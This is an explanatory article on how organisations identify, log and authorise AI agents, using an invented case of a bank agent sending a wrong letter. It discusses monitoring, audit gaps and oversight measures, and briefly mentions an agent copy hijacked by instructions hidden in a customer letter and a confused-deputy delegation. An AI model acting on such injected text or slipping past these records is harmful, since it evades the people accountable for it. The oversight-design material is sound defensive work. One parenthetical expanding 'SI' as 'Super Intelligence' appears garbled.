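# Identifiers, System Cards and Action Logs for AI Agents Inside Organisations

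## Why organisations keep records of their agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it act over many steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and look things up in internal systems. Organisations that run agents keep three kinds of record. An identifier is a unique string for each agent, so that staff can tell which agent took an action. A system card describes what the agent is for, how the organisation set it up and what it may do. An action log lists what the agent did, in time order. Employers have long kept rough equivalents for people (staff numbers, job descriptions, transaction records). The case for keeping them for agents rests on how agents work, particularly how much they do between human instructions.

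### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a model plus software that together plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. The central piece of that software is the harness, which carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it. The report calls the code that supplies tools and memory the scaffold, but "harness" commonly covers both.

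*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

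Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, so everything the model receives and returns passes through the harness. The harness is therefore the obvious place to write a log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness writes each event to a "session", an append-only log kept outside the harness so that it survives a harness crash.

An agent's prompt cannot replace an action log, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex, for example, replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic points out that messages a harness drops in this way can be recovered only if they were stored elsewhere. After an hour's work, an agent's prompt may no longer contain the exact database record that the agent read in the first minute.

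### Why nobody watches most of it

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between one user message and the reply. Typical numbers are lower. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). The study included only interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. It left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of the activity and may have no one watching.

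Claude Code asks a person to approve each step by default, but users can and do turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They still supervise the agent, but they have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which is sensible as long as somebody is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest ran past 45 minutes.

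Keeping approvals switched on also has a drawback. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. An approval on file then proves little more than that someone clicked.

Most of what agents do unwatched is harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

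### An invented case

Suppose a bank runs a correspondence agent that drafts and sends letters to customers. Three instances are running, all copies of one template with the same model, instructions and tools. An employee in the mortgage department asks one of them to write to a customer and confirm her new monthly payment. The instance hands the record lookup to a sub-agent, an agent it starts for this one job. The sub-agent queries the customer database and returns a record. The instance drafts the letter, sends the text to an outside service that lays it out in the bank's house style, and emails the document it gets back. All this takes less than a minute. Two days later the customer calls to report that the letter has her name at the top but another customer's balance and account number underneath.

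This could have happened in several ways. The employee may have typed the wrong customer number. The sub-agent may have fetched the record of another customer with the same surname. The outside service, which was handling many jobs, may have sent back someone else's document. Or the lookup and layout may both have been correct, and the model may have put the wrong figures in the draft, perhaps because an earlier customer's details were still in its prompt. The email would look the same in every case, but the fix and the person accountable would differ.

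The bank is slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues talked to insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and others in mid-2026 and found that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits, often with only one agent active at a time. Sub-agents were common mainly in coding tools. An investigation would be easier at a bank with a single agent and no outside service.

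### The investigator's questions

Whoever looks into the letter at the bank has five things to find out.

| Question | At the bank | Record that should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Which of the three instances, and which sub-agent | The identifier, repeated on every log entry |
| For whom? | Which employee made the request, and whether the sub-agent worked under the same authority | The employee's identifier, linked to the agent's, and the log of the handover |
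| With what permissions? | Whether the agent could read every customer's record or just the one it needed | The system card for the intended limits; the access system's own records for the limits in force that day |
| Doing what? | Which record came back, what went to the outside service, what left by email | The action log |
| Why? | Where the wrong data came in, and what led the agent to use it | The log for what the model had in front of it and the card for its instructions; for the rest, possibly nothing |

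NIST put a similar list to industry in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper, ask separately how organisations should identify agents, authenticate them, authorise them, handle authority that one party exercises "on behalf of" another, and make sure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. These were real questions and not a checklist with the answers held back. In November 2026 NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for the same project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, offered a summary of the comments received and was still soliciting more. (The page has "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI".)

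The job is harder than the table suggests because the answers are in different places. Reid and colleagues list this among the risks of using several agents on one task, since each agent's record covers only part of what happened. At the bank, the instance's log has the employee's request and the draft, the sub-agent's log has the database query, and the outside service has whatever its operator chose to keep. Somebody has to join these records, which is possible only if the same identifiers appear in all of them.

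The bank also can't count on the company that supplies the model to connect the steps of a task. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives from a customer's software into sessions of agent activity. If the bank doesn't keep a record of the whole task, quite possibly nobody does.

### Where the idea comes from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) proposed three measures for finding out who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. Agent identifiers would indicate whether an agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one. Real-time monitoring would flag problematic behaviour so that someone could intervene. Activity logs would record certain inputs and outputs so that investigators could review them after an incident. The paper also suggests attaching an "agent card", similar to an organisation's in-house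 system card, to the identifier. The card would describe the underlying system, the particular instance (its tools, permissions and goals, and whether a user or another agent started it), and the people and companies behind it.

The paper is mostly about governing agents from outside. In one example, a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, to investigate the agent or shut it down. Chan and colleagues concentrate on deployers because they can already see an agent's inputs and outputs. But they also include agents that a firm builds only for its own use, and name banks as a place where visibility may matter especially.

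People inside a bank already know that an AI agent wrote the letter, but they need an identifier to tell three identical instances apart. Because the bank is both the deployer and the user, and also wrote the agent's instructions, the organisation under investigation holds most of the evidence. In the regulator example, the deployer and the user are different parties.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives a more general reason for keeping records. Kolt, a law professor and co-author of the visibility paper, treats agents as a new case of an old problem in economics and law, in which the person or organisation that delegates work (the principal) knows less about it than whoever does it. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that all of them may work badly on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at superhuman speed and scale. A bank can't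 usefully dismiss or sue its correspondence agent, for example. Reid and colleagues conclude that each agent should have an identifiable person or body who answers for what it does. On that view, much of the purpose of keeping records is to trace an agent's actions back to a human being.

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. Detailed logs cost more to keep, take more expertise to read and reveal more about the people in them. In a blog post summarising the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan adds that information doesn't reduce risk unless somebody has a process for acting on it. Without such a process, the bank could have had a flawless log of the letter and still learned about it from the customer.

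### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Three terms from computer security describe what happens when an agent asks a system for something. Identification establishes which agent is asking, using an identifier unique to that agent in that setting. Authentication is the agent's proof that the identifier is its own, given through a credential such as a secret key or a signed token. Authorisation is the decision to grant the requested access. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines the underlying terms with human users in mind, but they apply well enough to software once an organisation has decided whether "an agent" means the model, the template or the running instance.

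The bank's access controls can work perfectly and the wrong letter can still go out. The sub-agent gives its identifier, its credential checks out, and the bank's policy allows correspondence agents to read customer records. It then reads the wrong customer's record, which it was also allowed to read. Access controls only limit which records an agent can read, so the bank needs the log to check whether the agent read the right one.

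People often let agents use their login credentials to get into data, applications and services, according to NIST. If a mortgage employee's agent looked up an account this way, the database would record that the employee had done it, and an investigator would start by interviewing someone who never opened the account. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the identity of the user or system operating it. It singles out financial transactions as needing non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party can't later deny having done something.

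### What records don't do

Monitoring and record-keeping often go together, but either can exist without the other. Chan and colleagues compare them to a messaging service's filters and chat logs, since a filter can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone storing the conversation. Similarly, some cloud companies that sell access to language models check for abuse live but keep no lasting log, because business customers worry about confidentiality.

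Monitoring works best for clear rules that software can apply instantly, and leaks of sensitive information are one of the paper's examples. A filter on the bank's outgoing mail that compared each account number with the recipient's would have stopped the letter, which is better than any investigation afterwards. But someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand. A log helps answer questions that nobody anticipated, such as how the wrong account number got into the letter. If the filter stored nothing, the bank would know only that it had blocked a letter, and the same fault could keep producing more.

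Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which is about understanding why an AI system generated a particular output. Suppose the bank's log shows that the sub-agent returned two records, and that the draft used the balance from the second. That is usually all the explanation a bank needs, since it can change the lookup so that only one record ever comes back. But the log doesn't show what happened inside the model when it had both balances in its prompt and produced the wrong one. If the lookup had returned a single, correct record and the draft was still wrong, the only open question would be what happened inside the model, and the bank couldn't answer it from the log.

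## What a unique identifier refers to and how it is issued

The bank's search for the cause of the wrong letter starts with an identifier in a log entry. That identifier might refer to the language model, which thousands of other companies also use, to the template of the correspondence agent, or to the second of the three copies running that day. All of these are correct answers to "which agent was it?", but they are useful for different purposes.

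Software gives a client identifier when it requests access to a system, but people who work on technical standards also haven't always been precise about whether this identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that the point came up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The vagueness did little harm with ordinary programs, since two copies of a payroll program do much the same thing, but two copies of an agent may behave differently.

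### Five things an identifier can name

In the table, a run is one job, from the employee's request to the agent's final message.

| Level | At the bank | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the bank rents | Finding other agents that may have the same fault | Whose agent it was |
| Template | The correspondence agent's design: model, instructions, tools | Finding the team responsible; stopping every copy | Which copy acted |
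| Version | The template as it stood on the day of the letter | Comparing behaviour before and after a change | Which copy acted |
| Instance | The second of the three running copies | Isolating one faulty copy | Which of its many letters went wrong |
| Run | The job that produced this letter | Collecting the lookup, the draft and the email | Whether other letters have the same fault |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier and some attributes. The identifier refers to one instance of an AI system, and it can be random or include information such as the time the instance started. An attribute is any information that might matter to someone dealing with the instance, such as past incidents, test results, its instructions or the instance that created it. The ID can contain these attributes or link to them. The paper compares an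 ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

The argument for identifying instances is that two instances of the same system can behave differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, one may have malfunctioned, or an attacker may have hijacked one. If hidden instructions in a customer's letter took over one of the bank's three copies, the other two would carry on normally. With only a template identifier, the bank would have to suspect all three.

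Chan and colleagues also argue that nothing already in use does the job of a unique identifier. System documentation describes the whole class, and user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's. The tokens that software uses to access online services usually identify a user or a device, and they don't carry over between services. Software can name an AI system in its requests, but an attacker can use the same name.

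Their "instance" is narrower than the bank's. It covers one user and one context window (the text available to the model), so it is roughly a single chat session. Regenerating a reply also creates a new instance. By that definition, the bank's second copy becomes a new instance whenever another employee starts a conversation with it, which is close to a "run" in the table. A bank buying "instance-level identity" should ask the seller which definition of "instance" it uses.

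The recipient of an ID also needs a reason to trust it. Chan and colleagues list three attacks. Someone may alter the ID on its way to the recipient, make up an ID and attribute it to a trusted author, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Encrypted connections protect against the first and digital signatures against the second. Inside an organisation, the third is the most likely and can happen without an attacker.

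### Clones, changed prompts, short lives and new models

Suppose the bank's engineers make a second correspondence agent by copying the first, including its settings file. The file contains the secret key for the customer database, so both agents now use the same key. The database can record only that somebody with the key read a record. NIST points out that such keys don't prove identity, because any person or program that has one can use it. Times and network addresses may show which agent it was, if the two ran on different machines and weren't both busy. Even then, the bank can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling the other's. The bank can fix this by giving each agent its own key, with a shared template identifier so that staff can still find all the copies, but it then has more keys to issue and renew.

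A fork is harder to handle than other clones because the copy inherits a task in progress. If the harness restarts from halfway through a letter under the same identifier, the log will contain two drafts and may not show which one the agent sent. Each branch needs its own identifier and a pointer to where the branches split.

Instructions can also change while an agent is working. Suppose a manager adds a rule about balances to the template when one instance is halfway through a letter. If the log identifies only the instance, an investigator will probably open the current instructions and judge the agent by a rule it never received. The bank needs to log a version identifier for the standing instructions at each step, while keeping one identifier for the whole run. A hash would work as the version identifier, since it is a short string computed from the text and changes if anyone edits a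 word. Treating every changed prompt as a new agent would be worse than logging only the instance, because the prompt grows with every tool result and one letter would be recorded as the work of a dozen "agents" with one action each.

The sub-agent that looked up the customer's record may have existed for less than a second. If it used the identifier of the instance that started it, the database would record the query under that instance, and the bank couldn't tell the two apart. But a permanent directory entry for each sub-agent isn't practical either. In Microsoft's system for agent identities, software that creates several linked entries in quick succession may get an error because the first entry isn't available yet. Microsoft advises trying again after increasing delays, but the sub-agent would have finished by then. Microsoft also limits some outside platforms to 250 identities per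 template, which a busy bank could use up in a morning.

It makes more sense for the harness to generate a random identifier when it starts the sub-agent and log it next to the parent's. Chan and colleagues propose the same kind of link between "ancestor" and "descendant" instances. The sub-agent's credential can expire within minutes, and nobody has to review or delete an account. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. For the bank, it makes sense to keep this information fixed for the template and temporary for the sub-agent.

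Suppose the bank replaces the agent's model but keeps its memory, a file of notes the agent has written about earlier jobs. In March the old model saved a note with a wrong account number, and in June the new model copies that number into a letter. If the bank gave the agent a new identifier along with the new model, nothing in the June agent's history links the error to the March note. If it kept the identifier but didn't record the change of model, staff can't check whether errors became more common after the switch. A plane keeps its tail number when mechanics replace an engine, and the maintenance record shows the change. The bank could similarly keep one identifier for the agent, put the model version on every log entry, and label each memory with the run that wrote it.

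The main definition in *IDs for AI Systems* leaves memory out, so it doesn't settle this case. According to the independent blog RebelAdmin, separating memory stores is a concern for the application, not identity. That is fair advice on how many identities to create, but somebody still has to record where the March note came from.

Recording several identifiers in each log entry helps in all four cases and takes up very little space. The drawback arises when the organisation shares those identifiers with outsiders. Flanagan worries about identifiers that let different services piece together one person's activities, and the bank's outside layout service could do this if the bank sent the same employee and instance numbers with every job. If the bank instead sent a random reference for each job, which only the bank could match to its own log, it could trace the letter just as well. The service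 may not need to know who is behind a request, since an agent can show that it has authority without revealing who granted it.

### What a shared service account destroys

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Most large companies have many, and lending one to an agent is the quickest way to give it access. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts awarded without competition, and suppliers' bank details that the agent has changed. The evidence consists of chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened.

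Suppose the bank's agent had shared an account with the program that prints monthly statements. The database would show that account reading thousands of customer records, including the wrong one, all with permission. Log analysis couldn't pick out the agent's reads, because the database never recorded which program made each one. The bank also wouldn't notice if the agent read thousands of records to write one letter, because that many reads is normal for the statement program. And it couldn't narrow the agent's permissions or shut the agent off without also stopping the statements.

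Giving an agent an employee's account is no better. Microsoft warns that when agents have ordinary user accounts, access rules written for people don't apply to them correctly, its detection of suspicious behaviour gets worse, and routine staff-account checks may remove their access by mistake. NIST is also concerned about agents that run on an employee's own computer, often under the local user account and with all the employee's permissions.

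### From registration to revocation

To issue an identity properly, the bank first enters the agent in a registry, a central list of the agents it runs, with an identifier, a purpose and the team responsible. Booth and colleagues suggest that the SCIM standard could automatically create, update and revoke the matching entries in other systems. The registry leaves out any agent that nobody registers, and NIST notes that agents on employees' own machines make a central list hard to keep.

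The entry also needs a sponsor, the named person who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. This shouldn't automatically be the engineer who built it. At the bank, the head of mortgage correspondence would be a better choice, because that person can say whether the agent should be writing to customers about balances at all.

Next, the running agent needs a credential. The simplest method is to put a password or key in its settings file, but NIST warns that people often leave such secrets unprotected in files and logs. Workload identity avoids this problem by checking what a workload (a running piece of software) is when it starts, instead of giving it a secret beforehand.

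The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for issuing identities to software. The bank's administrators record in advance how to recognise a genuine correspondence agent, for example by which program it is and which server it runs on. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a helper program on the same machine. The helper checks the agent against the administrators' description, a step called attestation. If they match, the helper supplies a signed document containing the agent's name and an expiry time. It replaces the document before it expires, and a thief who copies one can use it only for a short time.

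Attestation checks the software and where it is running, but not what the model has just read, so a copy hijacked by instructions in a customer's letter would still pass. Copies that fit the same description get the same name, so if the bank wants separate names for its three instances, it has to write a description for each that the other two don't fit.

With its identity established, the agent needs permission to use particular systems, and this is what OAuth 2.0 is for. The agent presents its credential to an authorisation server, which checks the bank's policy and issues an access token. The token typically specifies which system it is for, what the agent may do there and when it expires. The agent attaches it to each request, and the database checks it before answering. (A token can also name the employee for whom the agent is acting.)

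Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief would need to steal the key too. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

After that, somebody has to review the agent from time to time, because its job may have changed and permissions tend to accumulate. The last step is revocation. Disabling an identity stops it from getting new tokens, but some systems accept an existing token until it expires, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived. The bank should keep the registry entry after the agent is retired and never give its identifier to another agent, since old log entries will still refer to the original agent.

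### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra is a directory where companies keep the accounts of their staff and software. Entra Agent ID, which is generally available, extends it to AI agents and is one of the more fully documented systems of this kind.

Microsoft's system starts with a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent", whose blueprint holds its name, its publisher, the roles it may offer and the permissions it gets, such as reading the signed-in user's calendar. Sales teams for different regions, such as North America and South America, then each deploy the agent, and each deployment has its own agent identity. An agent that has to act as a user can also have an agent's user account.

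Microsoft recommends a unique identity for each agent instance, but in the sales example an "instance" is a team's deployment, which might run as many copies at once. RebelAdmin advises that extra copies of the same code are a matter of scaling and don't need new identities. A bank that followed this advice would give all three correspondence agents one agent identity. Entra's records would identify the mortgage department's agent, but the bank would need the harness's log to find out which copy it was.

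Agent identities can inherit permissions from their blueprint. An administrator can list which permissions to pass on or choose to pass on all of them. If the administrator chooses all, Microsoft automatically includes permissions that the blueprint gets later, so an agent's access can grow without anyone changing the agent. An investigator who wants to know what the agent was allowed to read on the day of the letter therefore has to check the blueprint's history as well.

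Microsoft separates owners, who handle the technical side, from sponsors. According to the software company Simform, owners are optional and sponsors are mandatory, with the creator as the default. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, but after a reorganisation or two the listed sponsor may not know the agent exists. A feature in preview lets administrators require sponsors to reconfirm periodically, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Another preview feature notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

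Administrators can disable one agent, every agent made from a blueprint, or all agents in the organisation. Sponsors can disable an agent but can't turn it back on, which seems reasonable because it makes agents easier to stop than to restart. Microsoft warns that a blanket ban could break existing agents and push teams towards ordinary application identities, which are harder to see. Access policies can also block agents, but EntraDiff reports that policies aimed at an agent identity don't cover requests the agent makes on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra treats the user as the subject of those requests.

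Deleting an agent identity leaves the agent's user account in the directory, according to Microsoft's FAQ. The account can no longer sign in, but it doesn't appear as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand. Microsoft also describes an automatic clean-up process. According to EntraDiff, the deletion guide for a time contained a note asking engineers to confirm whether that process covered these accounts.

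### When the logs show an application or a person

Microsoft Entra existed before AI agents and records their activity under older categories, such as the service principal, Microsoft's term for an application's own account in a company's directory. Microsoft added a field called agentType to its audit logs to identify the agents.

| Object | What it is | How its events appear | agentType value |
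|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The template | As application events | agenticApp |
| Agent identity | One deployed agent | As service principal events | agenticAppInstance |
| Agent's user account | An account with which the agent acts as a user | As user events | agentIDuser |

When an administrator creates an agent identity, Microsoft's log records the event as "Add service principal", as it would for any other application. The agentType field shows that the identity belongs to an agent, and the blueprintId field identifies its template. For anything that isn't an agent, agentType is "notAgentic". Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud listed the same fields in September 2026.

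The FAQ, however, warns that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, and that operations started by an agent's user account appear as a user's. It tells administrators to take the object's number from the log and look up the object's type separately. Microsoft doesn't reconcile the two documents. They are compatible if "by default" means that a search by category or event name returns agents mixed in with everything else, and that the investigator has to know about the extra field to tell them apart.

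An investigator who knows about this field could still miss the cases it should catch. A program that retrieves the logs gets the value agentIDuser only if it adds a special header to its request, and that value marks agents acting through user accounts, the ones most easily mistaken for people.

Another log covers requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches email, files and other data. The FAQ states that this log doesn't separate agents from other identities. If the bank's agent sent the letter through Microsoft's mail service under its own identity, the entry would show an application, with the agent's number in the application column. If it used its user account, the entry would show a user. In both cases, the bank would have to match the entry with the sign-in log to find out that the sender was an agent.

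The sign-in log has filters for agents, but Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that a company's existing alerts and reports won't recognise the new values until someone updates them. If a bank gives every agent a proper identity but doesn't make those updates, its security team may not see the agents in its alerts and reports.

### Existing standards or a new kind of identity

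NIST holds that organisations should adapt what they have. Its February 2026 concept paper proposed a project to apply existing standards to agents, and named OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM among the candidates. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. NIST's August post drew on those responses and described many of the difficulties as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". It promised a follow-up on principles for durable design, and the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared in October.

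The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agents are an evolution of AI and not a new paradigm. The Coalition said new work should focus on what is unique to agents.

A post on Cisco Community argues that OAuth and similar systems were designed mainly for human users or unchanging machines, and may not suit agents that appear, vanish and depend on one another. T. Devon Artis, who has published a design for short-lived agent credentials, makes a similar argument in a piece for the Cloud Security Alliance. Artis wants organisations to build credentials around how agents work instead of forcing agents into a model meant for other software. A reader commenting on NIST's August post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

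That reader is right, but the same objection applies to a new kind of identity, which also wouldn't have stopped the sub-agent from reading the wrong customer's record.

The objection about short-lived agents is stronger, though it applies more to products than to standards. SPIFFE and OAuth can both issue credentials that last for minutes. The delays and the limit of 250 identities come from Microsoft's directory. Artis's design follows the work of WIMSE, an IETF group on workload identity. NIST also cites WIMSE as building on existing protocols, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests.

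A stronger objection concerns agents that deal with other organisations. Another reader of NIST's post, from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, pointed out that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it, including its staff, servers and handling of keys. This hardly matters inside the bank, which has to trust its own systems anyway. But when the layout service's agent presents an identity, the bank is relying on a company whose procedures it can't see. NIST's project leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of its first phase. For agents that stay inside one organisation, NIST's argument is stronger. However, the bank still has to decide whether an identifier refers to a template, a copy or a single job, because the standards don't specify this.

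### How many agents have their own identity

Independent figures on how many AI agents have their own identities are hard to find. *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap* (Schneider, 2026) cites a ratio of 82 machine identities for every human one, from a 2025 survey by CyberArk, a company that sells identity-security products. That ratio covers all kinds of software and devices, so it doesn't show how many agents have their own identities. Schneider thinks most companies still treat agents like ordinary service accounts.

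Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Organisations may now adopt agent identities mostly through software defaults. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, to Entra Agent ID if they didn't already have one. Many organisations will therefore get agent identities without deciding who should sponsor them, and Simform points out that no role is responsible by default for deleting abandoned agents.

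## How delegation and messages between agents are recorded

The mortgage employee, the correspondence agent, its lookup sub-agent and the outside layout service were all involved in producing the bank's wrong letter. Identifiers distinguish these parties, but they don't show who was acting for whom or what each one passed to the next. Access tokens can list the parties on whose authority an agent reads a record, while traces link the steps of one task across several logs. Tokens and traces serve different purposes, and an investigator who confuses them can blame the wrong party.

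### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can use an employee's authority by impersonation or by delegation. In impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only the employee, for example after logging in with her password, so the log shows only her. In delegation, the credential identifies both of them, so the log can show that the agent acted for the employee.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, separates impersonation from delegation by whether the receiving system can distinguish the agent from the employee. Under impersonation, it can't. Another part of the identity system may have a record of the arrangement, but the standard doesn't require one. At the bank, it would be worth checking the login server's records before questioning the employee, since they may show that the server issued a token in her name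 to a piece of software.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, reports that agents often impersonate their users. An agent that uses a website by clicking and typing like a person has no alternative, because it never presents a credential of its own. If the bank's agent used an old application this way, it would be impersonating the employee regardless of the bank's policy.

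Impersonation can also cause mistakes while the agent is working. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the login had identified the agent and its limits, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

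South and colleagues want outside parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, identify the person it is acting for, and confirm that this person gave it the permissions it is using. They propose a signed credential that contains the agent's identifier and properties, its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, and information about the user. It would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many services already use for sign-in. The gain for the bank, which can already identify its agents, would be the signed link between an agent and the employee who gave it the job.

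### How token exchange records a chain

Suppose the correspondence agent already has a token for acting on the employee's behalf, and its sub-agent needs one for the customer database. The sub-agent's harness sends the bank's authorisation server a subject token, which represents the employee for whom the work is being done, and an actor token, which represents the sub-agent that will do it. The server checks both, applies the bank's policy and issues a new token that works only at the database. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

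The actor token is optional, but Jones and colleagues note that a request with only a subject token can't produce delegation. Even when a request includes both tokens, the server can choose whether to put both identities in the new token. A bank could therefore use token exchange everywhere and still have logs that show only employees.

The new token is usually a signed list of labelled values, called claims. A simplified version for the bank might look like this:

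```
{
  "iss":   "login.bank.example",
  "aud":   "customer-database",
  "exp":   "14:32:00",
  "scope": "read-customer-records",
  "sub":   "employee-4417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-subagent-9c2e",
    "act": {
      "sub": "correspondence-agent-2"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four lines give the server that issued the token, the system that should accept it, its expiry time and what it permits. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, here the employee. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the sub-agent, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the correspondence agent. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested. An impersonation token could have the same first five lines but no "act" claim.

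The database still has to log the whole chain. If it logs only the subject, the entry will read "employee-4417", just as it would under impersonation. South recommends writing the log at a checkpoint that every request passes through, such as a gateway, where software can read both identities. A gateway can also swap the token for a simple key that an older system accepts. The older system then logs only the key, so the gateway's entry is the bank's only record of the chain at that point.

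### Earlier actors and access decisions

Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. They treat earlier actors as "informational only".

Suppose the bank lets the lookup sub-agent read any customer's record, but restricts the correspondence agent to mortgage customers. The correspondence agent asks the sub-agent for a savings customer's record. The database returns it because the sub-agent, as the current actor, has permission, even though the token also lists the correspondence agent, which does not. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to it, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

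The nested claim doesn't prevent this, but it lets an investigator see afterwards where the request came from. The authorisation server has to prevent it, which it can do by giving the sub-agent a token with fewer permissions than its parent has. Reid and colleagues recommend this practice, called scope attenuation, at every delegation, along with a fresh check of authority before each privileged action. A token that covered only the requested customer's record would have stopped the sub-agent from fetching a different customer with the same surname, but it wouldn't have helped if the employee had typed the wrong customer number.

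The chain also leaves out what each earlier actor had permission to do. A nested "act" claim contains only identity information, so the database can't determine from the final token whether the correspondence agent narrowed the sub-agent's permissions. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose adding a separate record for each delegation. It would state who delegated to whom, when, and with what limits, and could include a short description of the job. The authorisation server would sign it, and the delegating agent could sign it too, so that neither could invent or deny a delegation alone. The agent's signature would be more useful in a dispute with another company than inside the bank, because the bank runs both the server and the software that holds the agent's key.

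Liu and colleagues also want the server to be able to pause a delegation until the user approves it, for example when an agent delegates to another for the first time. The mortgage employee asked for a letter and may not have known that a sub-agent would read customer records in her name. Asking her about every sub-agent would cause consent fatigue, so pausing makes sense only for unusual delegations.

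Other engineers have found that the existing standard leaves too much undefined. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that current specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) want common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking a chain. Some of their options reveal the full chain, and others only part of it or only the current actor, which would be enough for the bank's layout service.

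All three are proposals made to the Internet Engineering Task Force between April and June 2026, not finished standards. If the bank buys two products that both support the "act" claim, it should test whether a delegation chain stays intact when it passes from one to the other.

### Long chains, shared agents and absent users

South considers existing standards adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation's systems while its user is present. Recursive delegation, where an agent gives part of its job to a second agent and that agent gives part of it to a third, is harder because the system receiving the last agent's request has to verify the whole path back to the user.

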